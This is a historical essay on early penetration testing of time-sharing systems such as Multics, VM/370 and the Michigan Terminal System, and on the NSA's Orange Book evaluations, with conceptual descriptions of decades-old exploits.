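The testers put one trap door in the master library at MIT, inside an obscure supervisor routine. A caller who supplied the right 72-bit password could use it to read or change any word in ring 0. They had first chosen a different routine, but learned that programmers were about to revise and retranslate it, which would have erased their change. They moved the trap door just before the new release and reset the modification dates, because MIT's librarians checked them. MIT then installed the trap door when it made its next system tape.

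Accounts differ on how far the trap door spread. In 1979 Schell wrote that Honeywell had automatically distributed it to all Multics installations and could not find it even when the company knew that it existed and how it worked. Karger and Schell later described two separate changes and wrote that Honeywell never distributed one of them, the password-protected trap door in the 645. By their account, the company learned of that trap door at a briefing in spring 1973 and retranslated the routine to keep it from reaching other sites.

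The testers made another change to software for the 645's successor, the Honeywell 6180. This one was harmless as written, and someone would have had to alter one more instruction to turn it into a working trap door. Honeywell shipped it to customers, and the testers confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon. The 2002 version fits the 1974 report much better and is the one to rely on. Schell's article, a short plea to revive a cancelled programme, seems to have merged the two changes.

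Karger and Schell had hinted at the change in their report. Nobody found it until about a year later, when an intensive security audit at General Motors turned up a routine that returned an odd error. Van Vleck wrote that no one ever discovered a back door in any 6180, although Karger and Schell's source for the discovery is a history of the General Motors site that he edited. He may not have counted this back door because it was disarmed.

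The episode also raises doubts about Karger and Schell's statement that they left no trap doors behind. General Motors was running their altered code a year after the report came out and apparently had not agreed to take part in the experiment. The statement is true if Karger and Schell counted only working trap doors, but a customer might reasonably have wanted to be told about the altered code.

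The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Air Force could inspect and recompile it. Karger and Schell warned that this might not help. An intruder could alter the compiler, the program that translates source code, so that it inserted a trap door whenever it compiled the supervisor and reinserted the alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which turned out to be the Multics report.

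### Honeywell's new machine

The 6180 enforced the rings in hardware instead of imitating them in software, which removed all the flaws the testers had reported on the 645. The hardware also automatically checked the pointers that users passed to the supervisor.

MIT had already dealt with the moving pointer in February 1973 by forbidding that kind of pointer. Karger and Schell called this "rather brute force", because it closed one hole without solving the general problem of checking pointers. The 6180 went further by changing the underlying mechanism. Van Vleck wrote that the testers' exploit led two MIT researchers to propose the new hardware. That sequence is doubtful, since the 1974 report cites a 1972 paper on the ring hardware and dates the discovery of the moving pointer to 1973.

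The move to the 6180 also opened a new hole. On the 645, Multics kept a separate table for each ring, listing the programs and data that someone working in that ring could reach. The 6180 needed only one table, so the programmers merged the old ones. Some highly privileged routines appeared in the merged table twice, with proper restrictions on one entry but not on the other. An ordinary user could call such a routine by the number of its unrestricted entry and then shut down the system or read anything in it. The testers found this hole, confirmed it and built an attack in less than five working hours in total.

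On 14 September 1973 they used this hole to print an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974. Karger and Schell do not say whether they had offered to explain it. Schell based his warning about faulty fixes on this hole, though the error came from a major redesign, not a hurried patch.

Honeywell decided how to repair Multics, but the testers could check the repairs because they had also bought time on the company's new machine. Without that access, the Air Force would have had only Honeywell's word that the problems were solved.

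### What inside knowledge and an outside employer contributed

Karger and Schell denied a rumor that the attacks had worked only because the testers had special access. They thought a recent computer science graduate with a moderate knowledge of the published manuals and nine months' experience programming on Multics could have carried out the same attacks.

Their estimate is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the job to such a graduate. Karger and Schell benefited most from knowing the rules of the design and looking for places where somebody had made an exception. Someone who knew nothing about the stack base would not have guessed that the search for code depending on it was incomplete. But a patient outsider could have learned about the stack base from the source code, which was open to MIT's users. Knowledge of the software helped less with the hardware flaw, which took far longer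 to find than any of the others.

Their outside position mattered more after they had found the flaws. As a student at MIT, Schell had found at least one flaw that gave him complete control of Multics. He showed it to his colleagues, and they patched it. His professors had advised him to avoid security as a thesis topic if he ever wanted to finish. A few years later, similar discoveries led to a large development contract. By then finding flaws was Schell's job, and his employer, the Air Force, was a customer that Honeywell wanted to please, with generals who could talk to Honeywell's vice presidents.

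The same background may have made Schell and Karger generous to Multics when they recommended it as the base for a security kernel. Schell told Yost that he could never have worked out the security kernel without his experience of Multics. An evaluator with no history at MIT might have made the same recommendation, but would have been less attached to it.

### Two readings of the same flaws

Jerome Saltzer, who had supervised Schell's doctorate, kept MIT's official list of known security problems. In February 1974, he told his colleagues in *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) that none of the holes found so far was a fundamental design error. He called them "relatively simple implementation goofs" or local slips, which programmers could correct without changing any basic assumption. Schell was among the recipients.

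Four months later, the Air Force report concluded that Multics was "not certifiably secure" and that nobody should use it for multilevel work in an open environment, where some users might have no clearance. The two statements differ less about the flaws than about what follows from them. Karger and Schell also thought the design was sound. They attributed the hardware flaw to carelessness and the moving pointer to ad hoc programming. They judged that, with some improvements, Multics could serve people with secret and top secret clearances together, because all of them had passed some check for trustworthiness.

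Saltzer argued that each known flaw had a local cause and so could be fixed locally. Karger and Schell asked whether anyone could show that no other flaws remained. They had not looked for more than one flaw per area, and they had found new flaws on the new machine almost immediately. In 1973, ring 0 contained about 628,000 bytes of code and fixed data, too much for anyone to prove correct.

MIT's list partly supports both sides. It describes 22 unrepaired problems, 13 of which could let the wrong person read or alter information. The other nine could only slow down or crash the system. Most of the 22 look like local slips. For example, anyone could submit a deck of punched cards without proving who they were and have Multics place a file of start-up commands in another user's directory. The suggested fix was to notify that user that the cards had arrived instead of placing anything in the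 directory.

But according to the list, some repairs prevented only the most common accidents. A determined attacker could still exploit the underlying weakness in the queue that held messages between programs, and could still crash the system by flooding it with errors. The linker, a ring 0 program, had to interpret data supplied by users, and according to its entry it was hard to be sure that no other way to exploit it existed. The proposed solution was to move the linker out of ring 0, which was already a step towards the Air Force's answer, a smaller core with less in it to go wrong.

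The list was also incomplete. It omitted the duplicate table entries that the testers had exploited in Phoenix five months earlier, because Honeywell had not yet worked out the cause. So Saltzer's judgement covered only the holes that MIT had heard about and verified. He might well have reached the same judgement with the duplicate entries included, since a duplicate entry is also a local mistake.

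### Who could publish what

In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell complained that managers of penetrated systems were very reluctant to let anyone release the details. Most reports of penetrations therefore carried severe restrictions, which the two officers thought were often unjustified. They argued that secrecy did nothing to deter a skilled attacker and slowed the search for better solutions.

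Their own report carried no restriction. It included program listings that showed how the attacks worked, unlike any previously published account of the GCOS tests. The Air Force had paid for the work and Air Force officers had done most of it, so Honeywell had no obvious power to stop publication.

Karger and Schell delayed publication until programmers had fixed the flaws behind every penetration they described. They also mentioned finding other flaws in the 6180 but did not describe them. Saltzer took similar precautions with MIT's list of holes. He labelled each copy with the recipient's name and asked people not to reproduce it, so that programmers could fix the holes on a schedule instead of in a rush, but he did not want to deny the list to anyone with a legitimate use for it.

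These delays differ from the secrecy that Karger and Schell criticised because the reason for them was temporary. But in the meantime, other customers were running vulnerable systems without knowing it. The duplicate table entries remained a danger for at least six months after the demonstration in Phoenix.

Honeywell was quicker to publish, and before September 1973 it stated in a press notice that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force had now "certified" the system's security. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that this was false, and that Honeywell had not obtained the official clearance for public release that its contract required. The notice appeared in an internal company newsletter and a Phoenix newspaper. The testers quoted from it in the message they printed on Honeywell's console in September through a security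 hole in Multics.

Karger and Schell could not find copies of the newsletter or the newspaper article, so the exact wording is known only from their memory. But the episode shows why the right to publish matters even when a builder accepts a test. Honeywell turned a report of serious flaws into an endorsement, and readers in Phoenix had no other account to compare it with. *Fortune* described the console message in July 1974. Karger and Schell found the article somewhat sensational, and a later textbook version almost unrecognisable.

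### The security kernel and the end of the programme

The Air Force report recommended rebuilding Multics around a security kernel. Multics already had hardware that could route every request for data through a kernel and protect the kernel from tampering. The remaining work was to move everything unnecessary out of ring 0 until the code left there was small enough to check.

A kernel would also have made an evaluation depend less on who carried it out. Karger and Schell had found flaws by guessing where designers had cut corners, and different testers might have guessed differently. An evaluator could instead check a kernel against its mathematical model.

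Most experts doubted that such a model was possible, so Schell had two groups work on one in parallel, at MITRE and Case Western Reserve University. Both groups produced one. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force then collaborated on a kernel for Multics. According to Schell, they completed a formal specification and a fairly detailed design, but nobody built the kernel.

In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command, which oversaw Schell's division, ordered an end to the whole computer security programme. The work had stopped by September 1977. Schell wrote in 1979 that about $8 million of work was complete, and that a full prototype would have needed another $10 million over four years.

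Schell offered several explanations at the time. One was that the people behind the decision believed industry would solve the problem, since companies needed security too. He thought they overlooked that a company can go to court if its secrets are stolen, whereas the Air Force could not sue the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and so had to prevent the theft. Honeywell's behaviour supports him, because the company had improved Multics only after a humiliating demonstration and with the government paying half the bill. But there was some commercial demand, since General Motors and Ford wanted stronger protection.

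Lack of money was another partial explanation. The budget was too small to continue one part of the programme at the best pace, but the Air Force also cancelled parts that already had funds. Schell also blamed unclear responsibility. Staff offices could approve a computer's protections without being liable if those protections failed.

In 2012 Schell told Yost that the decision came from higher up, from the Pentagon's office for research and engineering, which had cut his budget every year. One of the office's main advisers on computers considered time-sharing a waste of a machine. As Schell remembered it, the office first called a secure multilevel system impossible, gave up one objection for another as the work progressed, and finally said that the system, "even if successful, would not be useful". Officials also complained that whenever they cut the programme to nothing, it doubled. Schell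 admitted this was roughly true, because he kept finding money elsewhere. Commanders below the Pentagon office could have challenged the decision, but the programme was too small for any of them to want to.

These explanations are compatible, since research officials could have driven a decision that Systems Command carried out, and both could have hoped that industry would fill the gap. But they all come from the man whose programme was cancelled, in two accounts more than 30 years apart, and nobody from the research office gives its side in either.

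The General Accounting Office, which audited for Congress, answered to neither the Air Force nor Honeywell. Karger and Schell cite its report of 5 April 1978 as another view of the termination, but don't summarise it. The report's title, *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control System*, names the command network whose GCOS machines had never become multilevel. Schell also remembered the office auditing his programme's finances, possibly in a separate inquiry, after someone suggested that something was wrong with them. He said the auditors could not trace all the money because the programme had spent more and achieved more than the government had ever paid for.

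## VM/370 and the Michigan Terminal System, tested with the builder's cooperation

While the Air Force was trying to shame Honeywell into improving Multics, IBM worked with the System Development Corporation (SDC), a software company, to test one of IBM's own operating systems, VM/370. SDC's final report is dated October 1973. *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) described the test publicly in IBM's technical journal. By the end of the decade, the University of Michigan's Computing Center had invited a class of students to attack the Michigan Terminal System, the time-sharing system it developed and ran.

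These testers did not have to persuade the builders to cooperate, so they could spend more time looking for flaws. The builders also gave them help that an outsider could not have demanded. In return, the builders kept considerable control over what happened next.

### A computer for every user

VM/370 gave each user a virtual machine, which looked like a complete IBM computer of their own. A control program divided the real computer into these virtual machines, and each ran its own operating system, with the user's programs on top. *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (Donovan and Madnick, 1975) compared this three-level design with the usual two-level one, in which everybody's programs run on one shared operating system. Under VM/370, someone who broke the operating system in their own virtual machine gained little, because they still had to get past the control program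 to reach data in other users' virtual machines.

But virtual machines still had to use real disks and printers. IBM computers operated these through channel programs, lists of commands for moving data between a device and main memory. Users could write their own, and a hostile channel program could overwrite protected system memory. VM/370 tried to prevent this by analysing channel programs before they ran. According to Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, this failed to stop clever "puns", code that looks harmless when checked but does something else when run.

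Channel programs were well suited to puns because they could alter themselves. For example, a command early in the list might overwrite a later one with data from a disk, so that the later command was no longer the one the system had checked. The moving-pointer attack on Multics had exploited the same gap between checking something and using it.

### The flaw hypothesis method

SDC had developed a procedure, the flaw hypothesis methodology, for testing its clients' computers. Clark Weissman described it in a company report in 1973, and his colleague Richard Linde published a conference paper on operating system penetration in 1975. Weissman's much longer account in the *Handbook* is a guide for the US Navy that he wrote in 1992 and revised in 1993. He was promoting his own method, but he also gave figures for how much work it took and how much it found.

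Ordinary testers check that a system meets its specification. Flaws have no specification, so Weissman's testers guess what a system might do that its designers never intended, write down each guess as a hypothesis, and test whether it is true.

The testing team begins by studying the system. The builder supplies design documents and code, and its engineers explain how the parts fit together. The team then holds long sessions in which everybody suggests possible flaws. Weissman lists ten productive places to look, starting with flaws that earlier testers found in similar systems.

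Testers fill in a one-page sheet for each suspected flaw. They rate the likelihood that it exists and the damage it would do as high, medium or low, which gives nine possible grades, and estimate the work needed to check. On Weissman's sample sheet, the suspected flaw is that a security officer's account still has the vendor's factory password. He rates likelihood and damage high and effort low. The tester tries a few obvious passwords and gets in with "ADMIN".

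Testers do most checks on paper, reading the code to work out whether a flaw could exist. They run a live test only if reading does not settle the question or would take longer. Weissman wants live tests to run on a separate copy of the system, because a successful attack can do unpredictable damage. A cooperative builder can provide that copy, which spares ordinary users crashes like those the Multics test caused at MIT.

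When the team confirms a flaw, it looks for the underlying cause and for other places where that cause may have produced flaws. In another IBM system, VS2, SDC's testers traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse in many places, so every copy of the macro carried the error. Correcting only the copy where the testers first noticed it would have been a clear case of penetrate and patch.

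The Michigan students based their version of the method on Linde's paper and Weissman's early report. Their version has three stages: suggesting flaws, confirming them and generalising from them. The *Handbook* adds a fourth, in which the testers recommend repairs, or other precautions if a repair is impractical.

### How much the method found

Weissman thought the best team was about four people working for no more than six months, because the work is exhausting and productivity falls after that. On a weakly protected system, such a team would typically write about 1,000 sheets, check the 400 most promising and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. That is one flaw for every one or two weeks of a tester's time.

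By these figures, such a team also never checks about 600 of the flaws it suspects. Those are the least promising ones, but if only 1 in 50 were real, the system would still contain 12 flaws that the team had already thought of, in addition to any that nobody suspected.

SDC's own results varied widely. Its 1976 analysis of VS2 reported more than 20 "exposures" in under 10 hours, and about one an hour from each tester after that. That rate is at least 40 times what Weissman estimated. VS2 may have been unusually weak, or the testers may have counted exposures that Weissman would not have counted as confirmed flaws. Readers can learn little about a system from a count of flaws unless the testers also explain what they counted.

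Researchers had hoped to make this work less dependent on individual skill. In 1974 Hollingworth and colleagues, who expected operating systems to need continuous testing over the next decade, proposed software tools for analysing them. Nearly 20 years later, Weissman reported that automated tools had not succeeded at finding flaws, the part of the job that needed the most thought. Systems differed too much for a tool built for one to be much use on another. The results of a test still depended on who was on the team, as Anderson had warned in 1972.

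### Using the builders' knowledge without their assumptions

The method makes testers rely heavily on the people whose blind spots they are supposed to avoid. Weissman even recommended putting the vendor's staff on the test team to guide the others through the design.

His list of places to look counteracts some of this influence. It includes the boundaries between parts of a system, such as the hardware and the software, or the software and its human operator. Different people design each side, and managers seldom make anyone responsible for the boundary itself. The list also includes any rule that the designers expect users to follow. If a manual limits names to eight characters, the builders can explain the rule, but a tester should type nine and see what happens. Testers also ask what the designers assumed about the machine's state at startup, because those assumptions are often hard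 to find in the documents or missing from them.

The builders explain how the system should work, and the testers look for conditions in which the explanation would be false. This is a reasonable way to find assumptions that somebody has stated or that follow from a stated rule, but it's less reliable for assumptions that the testers share. A team that starts from past flaws may also keep finding the same kinds of flaws.

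In the early 1980s, a sensitive government agency challenged a team of testers to reach a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. Within an hour the team had planted a trap door and was searching for the file. A small mistake in the planted code made a terminal print endlessly, and the agency's observer watched the team fix it from another terminal, again without permission. The agency stopped the exercise at once, convinced that it needed a proper test.

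Weissman thought such contests wasted effort, because the team had to build and debug a break-in when it could have been looking for more flaws. Karger and Schell had spent most of their hours on Multics building polished attacks, because they had to convince Honeywell. If a builder already accepts that flaws exist, testers can spend most of that time looking for them.

### Three harmless flaws in VM/370

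Linde and Ray Phillips, who wrote SDC's final report, developed one of the attacks from the VM/370 study. The attack combined three flaws, each of which Weissman classed as harmless by itself.

Programmers use breakpoints to pause a program at a chosen instruction. When a user set a breakpoint, the system copied the instruction at that point into its own memory and replaced the original with a jump to the system. When the user removed the breakpoint, the system copied the instruction back. A user could therefore store a few bytes of their choice in the system's memory. This was useless to an attacker as long as the system returned the bytes to where they came from.

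The other two flaws involved an operation that moved a long string of characters. If part of the string was missing from main memory, the move failed, and the hardware left behind the address of the system's memory map instead of the address of the string. The user's program could also regain control before the move finished.

The testers combined the flaws as follows:

1. They set a breakpoint on the same page of memory as the command for a string move, and chose a string that ran from one page onto the next.
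2. They started the move, regained control before it finished, and released the page that held the end of the string.
3. The move reached the missing page and failed, leaving the wrong address behind. At that moment the testers removed the breakpoint.
4. The system tried to put the saved instruction back, but it used the wrong address and wrote the testers' bytes into its own protected memory.

The bytes landed in a table that the computer consulted whenever something interrupted it, and this gave the testers control of the machine.

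The attack required close knowledge of the hardware and the control program, which a builder can provide. It also shows a weakness in ranking flaws by the damage each could do, because a team that checked only highly ranked suspicions might have discarded all three. Weissman's remedy was a daily meeting at which testers described what they had confirmed and looked for combinations, which he called "beading". This helps only with flaws that someone has already confirmed.

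### Twelve students at Michigan

The University of Michigan had used the Michigan Terminal System, or MTS, since 1966, and several other universities had adopted it. At Michigan it served about 25,000 accounts, with more than 250 people at terminals on a typical afternoon. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues published the results of the test in January 1980 in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*.

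The team was a graduate class in system programming. Its 12 members had used MTS for several years and had all taken a course in operating system design, but none had formal experience with penetration testing. Their main goal was to read or change files without permission, and a lesser goal was to crash the system. Everyone agreed to leave out physical entry, tricks played on people and weaknesses in administrative procedures.

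The Computing Center gave the testers all its internal documents and the code. Its staff lectured on the parts they maintained and offered to answer any reasonable question. This openness fit the designers' aim that current versions of MTS should resist users who had read everything. Until shortly before the test, one vital area of memory had been protected only by secrecy, a poor defence at a university where many people broke into computers for fun.

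That area was the system segment. Each user's job had one, which held the user's identity, privileges and accounting data. MTS made it inaccessible whenever the user's own code was running, and restored access when the user called a trusted system routine. The routine had to check that the user was not tricking it into writing somewhere forbidden.

Early in the project the students found a way around the address check in these routines. A program calling one of them supplied a list of addresses where the routine should put its results. The routine checked that every address lay in the user's own storage and then began work. But the list was also in the user's storage, so one result could overwrite another entry in the list with an address that had not been checked.

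Suppose that the system segment occupies addresses 5000 to 5999 and the user's storage starts at 6000. These numbers are invented, but the attack is the one the students used. They call a routine that reads a line from a file and returns its text, its line number and its length. Their list, with each entry taking up four addresses, looks like this:

| Location of the entry | Result to store | Address supplied |
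|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Text of the line | 8000 |
| 7004 | Line number | 7008 |
| 7008 | Length of the line | 8100 |

All three addresses pass the check. The students have numbered the line 5200, so the routine stores 5200 at address 7008, replacing the 8100 that was there. It then looks up where to store the length, finds 5200, and writes the length into the system segment. To plant the value 64, the students use a line of 64 characters.

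The students did not realise at first how much this let them do. As they learned more about MTS, they traced how its protections depended on one another and found that nearly all of them depended on the system segment. An attacker could change the identity stored there and open another user's files without touching the code that guarded them. An attacker could also switch off the software protection by changing a single bit, then use a privileged request to switch off the hardware protection.

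### What the students found and how they judged it

Once the team knew that writing to the system segment was enough to take over the machine, it stopped proving this for each flaw and looked for other ways to write to the segment. It found several, some like the example and others that exploited places where MTS had stored its own addresses in memory that users could change. The students also found passwords in memory that anyone could read, ways to get free computer time, and a rare sequence of instructions that effectively crashed the system. No direct attack on the file system succeeded.

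Knowing which protections mattered most saved the students a lot of work. They gave little attention to the input and output code, although they knew that other testers had found many flaws in such code. They reasoned that MTS built channel programs on users' behalf, so a user could tamper with one only after taking over the system. That is sensible if MTS always built the programs correctly. But this assumption was part of the builders' account of the system, and the students left it largely untested when they set the code aside.

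In a single semester, the students found flaws that the Computing Center's regular staff had missed, which some had doubted newcomers could do. Their success is good evidence that the staff had an insider blind spot. The students had plenty of inside information, but they had not helped write the code and were looking for ways to misuse it.

Hebbard and colleagues concluded that MTS gave its users "excellent security". They pointed out that an intensive effort had found only a few critical flaws, and that an attacker would need intimate knowledge of the system to exploit another. But their own account gives reasons to be less confident. They were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended, so many more may have remained. The staff of every university that ran MTS also had reason to acquire such knowledge of the system.

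Their advice on organising a team has held up better. They started with a student manager and three groups, each assigned to different parts of the software. This worked while everybody was learning, and let each group act as experts for the others. Later the division hindered the work, because weak points tended to lie between components. They recommended reorganising the team around the most important protections as soon as these became clear.

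The testers also kept a written report of every suspected flaw, including those that turned out not to exist, so that nobody checked the same one twice. They thought understanding the system thoroughly was far more useful than reading all the code. During the project, word of a flaw they had found leaked, and they became more careful about who could see the reports.

### What the builders still controlled

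The VM/370 study did not meet the Ware task force's standard of independence, because IBM took part in the test of its own product. SDC's independence was also limited, because it had a commercial reason to keep the clients whose systems it tested happy. Baum recounts in *The System Builders* that it began in 1956 as a non-profit organisation sponsored by the Air Force, but became a profit-seeking company in 1969 and had to compete for work. The Michigan students came closer to the standard because they did not work for the Computing Center and had no contract to lose, though they were studying at the university that owned the machine.

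Michigan's limits on scope were clear and probably wise for a class, but because of them the favourable verdict on MTS covers only its software. Weissman wanted testers to agree their goals and limits with the vendor in a written plan, which at least lets later readers see what the testers left out.

The clearest drawback of cooperation was that it restricted what testers could publish. Weissman wrote that testers must keep their findings "strictly proprietary", because a leak could kill a product and vendors would not open their code to people they distrusted. In 1993, 20 years after the study, he still listed SDC's final report on VM/370 among work that was proprietary or classified. The public had the 15-page article in IBM's journal, and specialists had a 1974 workshop paper by Weissman and L. A. Belady. Testers bound by such a rule could not have contradicted Honeywell's press notice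 about Multics.

In April 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, a US government agency, published a report on operating system security. Its authors tried to tell the people responsible for computers as much as possible while giving little help to attackers. The Michigan team promised to disclose flaws only to each other and the Computing Center, but later published a paper that described one critical flaw in full and the others in outline. According to the paper, all the known flaws were gone by then.

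It doesn't say whether anyone retried the attacks after the repairs. Weissman thought testers should retest each fix, then repeat the whole test on the repaired system in case the fixes had opened new holes. But his model budget of 24 person-months set aside only two for discussing flaws with the vendor and retesting individual fixes. It included no time for the full repeat, because vendors usually took longer to produce a repaired version than the test lasted.

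## From government evaluators to laboratories paid by vendors

Each test in the 1970s took place because a particular buyer or builder wanted it. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a permanent organisation inside the NSA to evaluate commercial products. It became the National Computer Security Center in 1985. Its evaluators compared each product with a published standard and put the rating on a public list, so a buyer could learn something about a system's security without hiring a tiger team.

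Marvin Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* explains why testing for individual clients had not been enough. Before becoming the Center's chief scientist in 1982, Schaefer worked at SDC, which sold penetration tests hoping that clients would then pay for proper repairs. But correcting a vendor's product cost more than any one client could afford, and vendors saw little demand for such repairs. Clients wanted quick patches and ordered SDC not to reveal the flaws that remained. Like Schell, Schaefer found that patches tended to make matters worse.

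Lipner credits the new approach to Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official who had funded security research. The department had been paying contractors to build secure systems, and Walker wanted it instead to publish criteria that computer companies would meet in the products they sold to all their customers. Companies disliked this less than building to government specifications. Walker considered putting the evaluators in a civilian standards agency, but the department chose the NSA. Schell became the Center's deputy director.

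### A ladder of seven classes

The standard came out in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and people called it the Orange Book after its cover. A MITRE report had proposed letting each vendor pick the requirements that suited its product from a menu. Schell objected that purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed a short scale of ratings. He won the argument, and a colleague borrowed the letter grades from bond ratings.

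Unlike the lower classes, the higher ones require mandatory access controls as well as discretionary ones. Discretionary controls let users decide who may read their files. Mandatory controls enforce the classification rules regardless of what users want, as did the checks that the Air Force added to Multics. The last column below lists systems named in a 1982 draft or in a talk by Schell that year as likely to reach each class.

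| Class | What it added | Expected example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that fail every higher class | None |
| C1 | Passwords and discretionary controls | Unix |
| C2 | Records of each user's actions; no leftover data in reused storage | IBM's RACF |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory controls | GCOS as modified for WWMCCS |
| B2 | A formal policy model, a structured design and a search for hidden ways to leak data | Multics as the Pentagon used it |
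| B3 | A core simple enough to analyse, in effect a security kernel | The kernel version of Multics that nobody built |
| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design | SCOMP, a small Honeywell computer with a kernel |

The example for B1 is surprising because a tiger team had judged the WWMCCS version of GCOS "insecurable" only a few years earlier. Schell evidently did not expect a B1 system to withstand a skilled attack. The Center's staff called the class "training wheels" and assumed vendors would soon move up to B2 or higher.

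Each class included all the requirements below it, so a strong design could get a low rating for missing one basic feature. SDC had built a version of VM/370 around a security kernel, and in 1982 the Center considered it a candidate for A1. But the kernel could not monitor individual users' actions when several users shared a virtual machine, so the product failed basic requirements from the C classes and, Schaefer writes, would have received a D.

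### Who did the testing and what they had to do

The National Computer Security Center's evaluators were government employees and staff from two non-profit organisations, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation, with an occasional outside consultant. The Center charged vendors nothing and could refuse a product. *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), its guide for vendors, explains that companies had to describe their expected market, and that the Center considered the product's usefulness to the government and its own shortage of staff.

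To get a rating, a vendor whose product was accepted had to hand over its source code and complete design documents, lend a working system and make its engineers available for questions. The Michigan students had received roughly the same access before it became a requirement.

The Department of Defense (1985) set minimum amounts of testing when it reissued the Orange Book as an official standard.

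| Division | Attempts of the team's own to get round the controls | Minimum hands-on time | Expected length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 20 hours | 1 to 3 months |
| B | 15 | 30 hours per person | 2 to 4 months |
| A | 25 | 50 hours per person | 3 to 6 months |

Even at C, evaluators had to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent, but only had to look for obvious flaws. From B1 upwards, they had to study the design, source code and object code and try to find every flaw that would let someone break the access rules. The vendor had to remove or neutralise each flaw, and the system then had to be retested to show that the fix worked and had not introduced a new flaw. This was much stricter than at IBM or Michigan, where the builders decided what happened after the test.

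According to IATAC, a technical information centre for the Defense Department, full penetration testing was required only for B2, B3 and A1. The Center's own team did this testing. *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems*, one of the Center's manuals, left vendors responsible only for functional testing, which checks that security features work as described.

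The minimum times were short. A division B team had at least three members, so it could meet the rule with 90 hours of work at the machine. Karger and Schell had put nearly three times as many hours into Multics. Evaluators could do more, and the team that tested Multics for its B2 rating did.

Final reports were supposed to be public, but the Center gave details of vulnerabilities only to the vendor and to government officials who needed them. A private buyer could learn a product's class but not how testers had broken in. Even a final report could be hard to get. The one on Multics, dated June 1986, carried a notice restricting it to government agencies and their contractors. In 2005, Van Vleck began looking for a copy he could publish, and he did not get permission until 2015.

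### RACF and the meaning of the words

IBM's RACF was an add-on that controlled access to files on the company's mainframes. The 1982 draft had named it as an example for C2, but in 1984 the Center gave it C1, a rating no other product ever received. Schaefer, who presented the certificate, recalled that he and the Center's director were more embarrassed than IBM's representative.

Lipner attributes the lower rating to leftover data. RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the system too much. Schaefer instead blames the audit records, which IBM let customers switch off for speed. C2 required both protections, so both men may be right. A competing product, ACF2, did clear leftover data and received a C2 rating at about the same time.

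IBM could have predicted the problem with leftover data by reading the Orange Book. Other disputes were over terms that looked clear until someone tried to apply them. C2 systems had to control access to "named objects", such as files. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether this included the channels programs used to send each other messages. They also argued about whether operators in a locked machine room, who could pick up the printouts, had to log in and leave audit records like everyone else.

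In 1985 the evaluators opened an online forum for such questions on the Center's Multics computer. It collected more than 2,500 entries over 15 years. In a 1988 entry, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant", a definition that a vendor could not design a product to meet.

The people who wrote the Orange Book could not settle the arguments either, because they often disagreed with one another when evaluators asked them what a phrase meant. They had worked together for years and, as insiders, had taken their shared vocabulary for granted. Schaefer also regretted that no contract lawyers or experienced purchasing officers had reviewed the drafts.

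### Complaints from both sides

Vendors complained that evaluators invented requirements. One former vendor employee told Lipner that if a product did not work as the evaluators thought it should, they "made up" an interpretation of the Orange Book to match. That employee's company had a computer used only for administration, with no untrusted programs or users on it. The evaluators still insisted that its security software be isolated from everything else on the machine.

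Schaefer largely confirms the complaint. The Center treated its interpretations as precedents, like court rulings, and they always seemed to add requirements, which he calls "criteria creep". An interpretation could take weeks, months or even years, and until it came, the evaluators could not give the vendor reliable advice. Sometimes the hardware became obsolete before then and the vendor abandoned the product. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and vendors resented them for knowing less about building systems than the engineers whose work they judged.

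The evaluators, for their part, complained that vendors wanted ratings for products they had hardly changed. Disputes were especially common when companies sought C2 or B1 ratings for existing systems. Olin Sibert, the consultant who helped break into Multics, thought the Center's senior staff had an unrealistically favorable view of some products and were surprised to hear about missing features. He said the evaluators were applying the book they had been given, and if its writers had meant something else, they should have written it differently.

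Both complaints could be true of the same evaluation. For C2, the Orange Book required little design documentation beyond a description of the approach to protection and of how the product's parts connected. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding much more because they could not understand the systems without it. Their reason was good, but a vendor that had budgeted for the written requirement could reasonably feel cheated.

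### When the evaluators helped the candidate

Sibert recalled some effort to write the criteria so that Multics would pass at B2. The evaluation still ran from December 1982 to September 1985, and Schaefer thought the evaluators were making a special effort to find fault with Multics and, by extension, with Schell. Schaefer pressed the Center's managers to end long delays on at least two products, including one at A1 and one at B2.

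The evaluators found that Multics lacked several things the Orange Book explicitly required, including an adequate record of successful access to files and enough tests of its security features. Sibert said the team made many compromises to finish and relied heavily on Honeywell's promises of future work. Multics's owners cancelled it in June 1986, the month of the final report, and the promised work never happened.

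The team also depended on people with close ties to the product. Honeywell had hired Sibert to teach the evaluators how Multics worked. They then wanted his help, so he became an NSA consultant while still doing other work for Honeywell. His quick success in the penetration test suggests that his ties to Honeywell did not stop him from testing hard, but they would have disqualified him under the Ware task force's standard.

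David Bell, co-author of the mathematical model behind the mandatory controls, was working at the NSA at the time. When he reviewed Honeywell's documents, he found nothing that connected the design of Multics to the model it was supposed to follow. He volunteered to write the missing explanation, then revised it with the Multics designers until they agreed. This probably improved the explanation, but it meant that an employee of the agency awarding the rating had supplied part of the evidence for it.

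### Few products and few buyers

By the end of 1990, after seven years of ratings, the Center had completed 20 evaluations. Only three products had reached B2 or above, and only two of those, Multics and SCOMP, were general-purpose operating systems.

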